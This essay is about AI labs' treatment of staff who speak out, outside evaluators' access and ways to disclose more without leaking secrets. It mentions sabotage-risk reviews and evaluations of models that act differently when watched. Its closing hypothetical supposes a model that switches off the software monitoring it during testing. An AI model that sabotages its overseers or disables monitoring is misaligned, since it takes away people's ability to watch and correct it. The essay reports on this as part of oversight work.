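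Greenblatt's two roles made it harder to tell authorised messages from leaks. As METR's contractor, he was helping with an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to. At Redwood, he had drafted a proposal to limit the kind of model design that OpenAI most wanted to keep secret. An employee could send him an authorised message about the Hugging Face logs and, a minute later, leak confidential information by mentioning the design of a new model. Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal too. If so, whether he leaked anything depends on what he wrote, and the best evidence for both sides may have been lost when the messages disappeared.

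### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI does not appear to have told the public:

- what information each of the three mishandled, and who received it;
- which written rule each of them broke, and whether it was in force at the time;
- what the further breach of trust was, and whether it told the researchers about it;
- who gave The Information its story;
- what happened to the other employees it questioned.

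People have filled the gaps with rumours, including one that the three had shared a memo meant for the board. The three call this a mistaken assumption and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

A company can have decent reasons for saying little about a dismissal: former employees may sue, they have some claim to privacy, and describing the mishandled information could reveal it. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that there may be legal, ethical and practical obstacles to a full explanation, although he is sceptical of OpenAI because of its record. But OpenAI could still publish its general rules, including whether staff may message evaluators on Signal and who must approve a document before it leaves the company, without mentioning the three researchers.

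The researchers asked for such rules for staff, writing that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" when conduct that was normal one month leads to dismissal the next. None seem to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI signed agreements that month with four outside assessors, but these cover particular projects. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from what Sam Altman had promised.

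On 29 October, Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November, and no reply seems to be public. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", though talking to METR would not normally count as a protected disclosure.

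Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, OpenAI's claim that it welcomes internal criticism could be true and still offer staff limited comfort, since they also need managers to act on it.

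California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents. No court has tested these allegations yet. The state's lawyers also quote current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control. Quoting employees in this way makes company lawyers wary of candid remarks, even ones that contain no secrets.

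### The 2024 dismissals

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to work on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relayed a report that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. The Decoder speculated that the case might concern Q*, an OpenAI project the press had recently reported on, but outsiders could neither confirm this nor rule it out.

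Aschenbrenner later gave his version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Zvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning about weak security at OpenAI and taken his concerns to the board. He told Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety, which he had checked for sensitive details and then shown to three outside researchers for feedback. He said such sharing was normal at the company. Izmailov does not seem to have given a public account.

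Aschenbrenner's story closely resembles Balesni's. Both say they removed the secrets from a document and showed it to outside experts, as colleagues commonly did. OpenAI may have disagreed about what counted as a secret. The main difference is that Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which act he was fired for, so he could describe it and let the public judge. Zvi argues that this made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced its handling of the 2026 case. He has no direct evidence, but companies do have an incentive to give vague reasons, which are harder to contradict. Vague reasons also give remaining staff more to fear.

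A specific reason for a dismissal helps the remaining staff only if they believe it. OpenAI said it fired a safety executive in January 2026 for discrimination, but she called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. She had opposed AI erotica on ChatGPT, and whether her colleagues conclude that opposing a product is safe will depend on whether they believe OpenAI or her.

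### Cases at Google and xAI

Google and xAI have also acted against employees over public statements. In 2022, Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had publicly claimed that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, was sentient. The company said he had violated its employment and data security policies. Lemoine had also published conversations with the chatbot, so his dismissal is weak evidence of whether Google would have tolerated his opinion about its sentience alone.

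Benjamin De Kraker left xAI in February 2025 after posting his personal ranking of AI models for coding, which included the unreleased Grok 3. By his account, xAI told him the post confirmed that Grok 3 existed and that he had to delete it or lose his job, and he resigned instead. Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, had already talked publicly about Grok 3, so if De Kraker's account is complete, xAI threatened to fire him for confirming something that was already public.

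No comparable case at Anthropic seems to be public. That may reflect greater tolerance, but a lab can also discipline staff or settle with them without outsiders hearing about it.

### Resigning in order to speak

Some employees leave before they say what they think. Jacob Coxon said METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had been "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" for him. His resignation from Anthropic days after that moment, in September 2026, drew wide news coverage.

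Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks expressed fears similar to Coxon's while still working at Anthropic, and no report suggests that the company punished them, so Coxon may not have had to leave to give his public warning. Leaving may have gained him credibility and attention, since he no longer depended on a salary from the company he was criticising. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, he also pledged in November to donate his equity, and that pledge should answer anyone who suspects him of profiting from a technology he considers so dangerous.

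David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, went further than Coxon's colleagues in criticising his own employer. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In an interview published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that this approach had worked well for chatbots. But he argued that AI agents that act in the world need the kind of redundancy found at airports and nuclear power stations, where one tired mechanic's mistake does not cause a disaster.

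Robinson said that when he looked around inside OpenAI, its safety efforts were "not in the right ballpark". He cited no internal test or document in the interview to support this. After resigning, he no longer answered to press officers or managers, but he was presumably still bound by his confidentiality agreement, so listeners still had to rely on his judgement.

Earlier resignations followed the same pattern. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote after leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left. In February 2026, the same week that news of the executive's firing broke, another OpenAI researcher quit and warned in The New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users.

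These cases show that some people found it easier, or more effective, to speak from outside, but not how many others wanted to speak and stayed silent. Resignations also have mixed causes. Leike complained that his team was short of computing power, and he might have left over that even if he had been free to say anything.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

Most of the evidence that punishment has silenced staff is testimony. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he has a dispute with OpenAI and was repeating what unnamed people had told him.

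Daniel Kokotajlo had described a similar problem two years earlier. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, the problem began before the 2026 firings.

OpenAI staff still spoke fairly freely in the meantime. According to the dismissed researchers, 394 employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and shortly before his dismissal Korbak publicly praised his freedom to criticise the company. His praise was one of the best-known pieces of evidence for OpenAI's tolerance. The researchers wrote that they had been able to disagree openly until the week they lost their jobs. Their claim of a sudden change is more believable because they did not say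 OpenAI had always silenced people.

People who publicise a dismissal can add to the fear they describe. Wang warned remaining staff that "you could be next, without being told why", and Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, told staff at every lab that they could lose their jobs at any moment. Both may have been giving sound advice, but a colleague who became more cautious after reading their warnings would be reacting partly to the warnings and partly to what OpenAI did.

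Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have cited a survey of staff, so outsiders have to interpret employees' silence. Zvi noticed that no current OpenAI employees had commented on the firings. They may have been afraid, followed instructions from the company's lawyers, known too little to comment, believed OpenAI, or thought it improper to discuss former colleagues in public. Similar uncertainty followed the departures of 2024, when Fortune (2024) noted that dozens of people at OpenAI still worked on safety and asked whether they shared the concerns of those who had left.

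Counting public statements would not settle the question either. Suppose that before the firings, OpenAI staff posted 100 critical remarks a month, 30 of them by the three researchers. The total would fall to 70 even if nobody else changed their behaviour. If it fell to 50, fear might explain the further drop of 20, but so might a quieter month for news or a deadline at work. The total could also stay at 70 while people replaced their most useful criticism with safer remarks.

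An anonymous survey, run repeatedly by outsiders, would be more informative if it asked about specific acts, such as cancelling a meeting with an evaluator or deleting a draft in the previous month, and the reasons for them. The results would still depend on whether frightened employees trusted the survey to be anonymous, and some probably would not after OpenAI's investigators had asked to look through personal phones.

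Employees' silence may matter most in private. After the Journal's report, Wang said she was worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An employee who answers an auditor's question correctly but leaves out the worrying part has broken no rule, and the auditor may never know what was missing.

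## Ways to say more without revealing secrets

The researchers OpenAI dismissed complained that staff had to guess what they could share. A company can reduce the guesswork by telling employees which of the things they read at work are already public.

### Sorting material in advance

According to his comment in *Asks for Anthropic*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds based his safety courses for Anthropic staff on AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that also runs outside the company.

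Other labs could easily copy his approach. The trainer would label every reading and add a public link where one exists, so participants would leave with facts and arguments they can repeat without hunting for a source. The trainer would do this once for everyone, but would have to update the labels when the company publishes more.

Hatfield-Dodds's description is the only public evidence of how his courses work, and it includes no figures on whether participants speak more often or leak less. Labels can also fail when an employee learns in a confidential session that the company takes one obscure public paper very seriously, because recommending that paper to everyone could reveal the company's interest in it.

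### Cleared facts and closed subjects

A lab could also keep a list of facts that staff may repeat without asking permission. Each entry would need exact wording, a public source and the date someone last checked it. Communications and security staff would have to compare each new entry with the old ones, in case the combination reveals a secret.

Such a list would mostly save time and prevent memory errors. In the earlier example of a post with 20 claims, the author had a 33 percent chance of misremembering the source of at least one. If 15 of those claims came from the list, only five would depend on memory, and the chance would fall to about 10 percent.

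Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows what the entries might look like. It scores OpenAI's disclosures one by one. One entry names the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect public web pages, explains how website owners can block it and quotes an OpenAI document as the source. An employee could safely repeat all of that. But outside researchers compiled the report, so staff can't treat an entry as permission to elaborate.

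Managers could misuse a list of cleared facts by treating everything missing from it as forbidden. Staff could then discuss only approved subjects, which was Ben Pace's complaint about Anthropic. The company could prevent this by stating that the list covers facts about its work, and that employees can express opinions that aren't on it.

Alongside that list, the company needs a short public list of questions that no employee will answer, whatever the truth is. It could include questions about unreleased models and launch dates. An employee could then refuse a question by pointing to this second list, and listeners would have less reason to take the refusal as a hint.

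Senior people have to follow the rule too, and they may be the most tempted to break it. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist publicly called a report about a new model's design "confused". If OpenAI had a rule against discussing model designs, his comment would have weakened it, because readers could take OpenAI's silence about the next such report as a sign that the report was accurate. A company might also keep adding embarrassing subjects to the list. Publishing a reason and an expiry date for each entry would make that harder.

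### Research blogs

A blog makes it easier to publish results that are too minor for a paper. Researchers can post a short note on a failed experiment, say how unsure they are, and correct it later. They still have to write the post, and someone at the company has to approve it, ideally within a fixed number of days.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have blogs for alignment research. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, links to a post on OpenAI's blog about how models behave when they are aware of being evaluated. On Anthropic's blog, Bowman, Wagner et al. (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the risk that the company's own models would secretly work against people. Alongside it, they posted one review by colleagues and another by METR.

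METR received a draft of that report on 20 August 2025, almost ten weeks before publication, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions. A blog also allows shorter posts, but the company's secrecy rules still apply, and readers can't tell from either company's posts how many drafts it turned down. If a company approved good news for its blog more readily than bad news, the blog would mislead readers in the same way as selective approval of papers.

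### Better places to ask, and better questions

Samuel Marks disliked having to answer for all of Anthropic whenever he joined a technical discussion. One commenter suggested in reply that the company's leaders reliably engage with critics elsewhere. Dario Amodei could open comments on his blog and answer in depth, or the leaders could hold a quarterly question session on LessWrong. Staff could then redirect general complaints there, and the commenter promised to support them in keeping other threads on topic.

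For this to work, the company would have to fix the dates in advance, let the public vote on the questions, and answer the most popular ones even when they are awkward. If a question falls under a closed subject, the leader should say so and leave the question visible. Employees could link to the answers for months afterwards. Leaders and their press staff would bear most of the burden, which seems fair because they make the decisions that people ask about.

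Such a session could have been useful in the argument over whether Anthropic had promised to stay behind its competitors. Zach Stein-Perlman's 2024 list asked the company to confirm whether its Responsible Scaling Policy had replaced an older policy against public launches that meaningfully advanced the frontier, and Amodei could have settled that question there. The list also requested the bug bounty programme that Anthropic had committed to, an item Stein-Perlman later marked as done. Numbered public questions make it easy to see which ones a company has dealt with. Even so, Stein-Perlman came to think that publishing the list had been a poor use of everyone's attention, so a session would probably work better with a few good questions than with a long list.

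Leaders can still avoid the most important question or answer it with a slogan. They may also make a remark that people later treat as a promise, which is a good reason to publish a transcript and correct it openly.

Readers can reduce the strain on staff without waiting for the company. Marks proposed that readers discuss a technical point for longer before asking Anthropic to act on it, and that they stop assuming an employee shares the company's supposed opinion. Instead of "Anthropic thinks alignment is easy, so why won't you slow down?", a critic could write, "My understanding is that many Anthropic staff expect alignment to be easy. I think that's wrong, because..." A critic who also wants the company to change course can say separately that Anthropic is making a mistake if the argument is right.

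These habits have no downside for the company. Moderators can encourage them on a forum, but can't do much about posts on X or a journalist looking for a quotation. Critics also have some reason to resist, because a company benefits when people spend weeks on details and never discuss its conduct. They would have less to lose by keeping technical threads on topic if they knew that leaders would answer complaints about the company's conduct elsewhere.

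### Reviewers who see the whole document

None of these remedies helps an employee whose best evidence is secret, but a lab can show that evidence to outsiders who agree to keep it confidential. They can then tell the public whether the published version is fair.

For the pilot sabotage report, Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the version with its proposed cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the cuts on four criteria:

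- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public;
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- whether any cut was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR attested that the cuts were relatively small and that the public version marked where each one occurred, so readers could be confident that nothing else was missing. The removed passages described how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. METR agreed that disclosing these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

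Only two of the removed items mattered to METR's assessment of the report's claims. One was an estimate of how much Anthropic had increased the effective computing power used in training between earlier models and Claude Opus 4, and the other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR thought both should stay secret but recommended that the report summarise what was missing, and the final version did. Readers therefore knew that part of the argument depended on evidence they couldn't see. Overall, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

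METR also disclosed the limits of its review. It could not directly verify the computing estimates. It had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, and that METR had received all the information that researchers would consider essential. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time of publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR's questions are public, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers.

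One question on the checklist led Anthropic to change its report. Anthropic at first indicated that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic also published further details alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, but Ryan Greenblatt was pressing it in public on the same subject, so outsiders can't tell whose questions did more to prompt that publication.

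This is good evidence that a reviewer can improve a company's statements as well as vouch for them. An employee who sincerely repeated Anthropic's first answer would have been wrong, and hardly anyone outside the company could have noticed.

A company could also get a reviewer's approval and then rewrite the document. METR guarded against this when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the February and March versions, explained how its reviews differed, and promised another if the final text changed in a way that affected its opinions (METR, 2026). METR did much the same in May for a section on whether AI could dangerously speed up Anthropic's research. That review also drew on evidence from a previous one, including answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

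METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews by early November 2026, two of which covered sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Reviewing one section at a time leaves gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed to an incident that Anthropic had redacted from the August report. It added that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, could demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so.

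The terms of a review also determine how much readers can conclude from it. METR had signed a mutual confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic checked the 2025 review before publication. METR considered this reasonable and reported that Anthropic made no changes. The rules were looser for METR's study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participant could withdraw without the public hearing about it. Readers therefore cannot rule out that a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it warned that it had not designed this pilot to provide robust accountability.

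Every reviewer adds another way for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, someone systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information got out.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer who receives a finished report relies on the company to have included the right things, while evaluators who work inside the company can look for what is missing. In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds told Stein-Perlman that AI safety had no auditors or audit standards yet, and asked how a lab should choose among candidates, what access it should give them and who would decide what they could say. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that these questions were still unsettled. Outside evaluators often had limited access, information and time, and the European Union's code of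 practice called for "appropriate" access without defining it.

Amodei and Sam Altman both pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The terms that followed differ widely.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
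| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and findings based on staff remarks need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

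Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except on the few excluded subjects.

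Under this rule, ordinary Anthropic employees now have a fairly clear idea of what they may tell anyone on the METR team, unlike the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the contents. But the exclusion of model architecture could matter a great deal if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

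Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. CNA describes three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, though Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. Accenture, a consulting firm, raises a different concern. Anthropic will pay for its evaluation directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with the lab should do this job.

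OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

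Not everyone doing the work claims to have the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, are due to start in early December. They will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. In return, Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

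Apollo Research has similar rights to describe its limits, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rules on publishing what staff say are tighter. Zvi quotes Apollo as explaining that it can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limited its conclusions. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report.

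Employees can't easily approach Apollo in confidence. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report carried in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

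Time matters as much as access. When METR and a Redwood researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the agreements support the article's main complaint about limited access. Apollo's four months are a clear improvement on six days.

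Zvi's more basic criticism is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the question a podcast host is most likely to ask an employee, and the employee will still have no independent finding to cite.

### Asking everyone at once

A survey lets staff say what they think without having to answer for it in public. It can also correct the impression that everyone at a company holds the same view. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers on how they use AI tools, which shows that technical staff will answer questions about their work. A survey about safety or fear of retaliation would be more sensitive.

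A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that outsiders write survey questions for a lab to ask its staff, since the lab may lack the time to write them or not know what to ask. For a sensitive subject, it would be better for an outside group to collect the answers too, and for the lab to agree beforehand that the group may publish the totals whatever they are.

The questions need careful wording. Another reader objected to asking how much AI speeds up people's current work, because companies do different work once they have AI. A question about fear should be about a specific act, such as abandoning a public comment in the past three months because of how the employer might react.

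Survey totals can still expose individuals. If three people in a team of 12 say they dropped a comment, and the same survey finds two out of 11 after one person leaves, everyone can guess how that person answered. The organisers should publish figures only for large groups.

Employees who don't trust the organisers could get stronger protection from a method called *randomised response*. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says yes if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is true. If a proportion *p* of staff really did drop a comment, the expected share of yes answers is

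0.5 + 0.5*p*

So if 65 percent say yes, the best estimate of *p* is 30 percent. With 400 replies, the added noise raises the margin of error to about 9 percentage points, roughly double that of an ordinary survey, but people may answer more honestly. The method can't correct for people who don't reply, and the most frightened employees may be among them.

### Rewriting an answer about a delayed model

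Suppose a lab planned to release a model in October. In September, testers found that it sometimes switched off the software monitoring it, and managers postponed the launch. The company has announced neither the date nor the problem, but rumours are spreading. A podcast host asks an employee whether the next model is late because it failed a safety test. The employee has prepared this answer:

> People read too much into rumours. We haven't announced a launch date, so we haven't missed one. Every model we've released has passed our safety tests, and we'd hold one back if it failed.

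The employee could defend every sentence as true, yet most listeners would conclude that the model is on schedule. A better answer would be:

> I never discuss unreleased models, including whether one is late or how it did in tests. I'd give the same answer whatever the truth was. Our published policy requires us to add safeguards before releasing a model that fails its safety tests, but I can't vouch for how we apply that to anything unreleased. We also haven't promised to announce delays, so our silence isn't good or bad news. Our outside evaluators' reports are better evidence than my word, and they list what the evaluators couldn't check.

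The remark about rumours had to be removed because it hinted that this one was false. The employee instead refuses a whole class of questions and says what the class includes. The second sentence is true only if the employee and their colleagues have always refused such questions. If one of them denied a false rumour last year, the employee should leave that sentence out and accept that the refusal may reveal something.

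The line about the launch date was accurate only because the company had kept the date secret. The employee drops that line and later tells listeners that the company hasn't promised to announce delays, so they know not to take silence as reassurance.

The host had not asked about released models, so "Every model we've released has passed" did not answer the question. "We'd hold one back" sounded like a promise on the company's behalf, and the employee was confident in it because they had just watched managers hold a model back. The new version cites the published policy, which anyone can check. Reciting the policy could still mislead people if the company were ignoring it, so the employee declines to vouch for how the company applies it. They have to include that sentence even when nothing is wrong, or listeners could infer a problem whenever it appeared.

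If the lab has evaluators who are allowed to publish, referring to them gives listeners something better than the employee's word. Under terms like Transluce's, the evaluators' reports would not cover an unreleased model, so the employee mentions the list of things the evaluators couldn't check.

The answer has grown from 34 words to 90, and an editor may cut it to the first sentence. That sentence is still true and reveals nothing confidential, but readers would lose the explanation of the gaps. The lab could add the full version to its list of cleared statements so that staff don't have to write it themselves.

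The new answer doesn't need "speaking only for myself", because it contains no personal opinion about what the company should do. The employee might want to add an opinion, such as that labs should always announce when they delay a model for safety reasons. That is safe if the employee has often said so before, but saying it for the first time in the week of the rumour would give listeners a strong hint.
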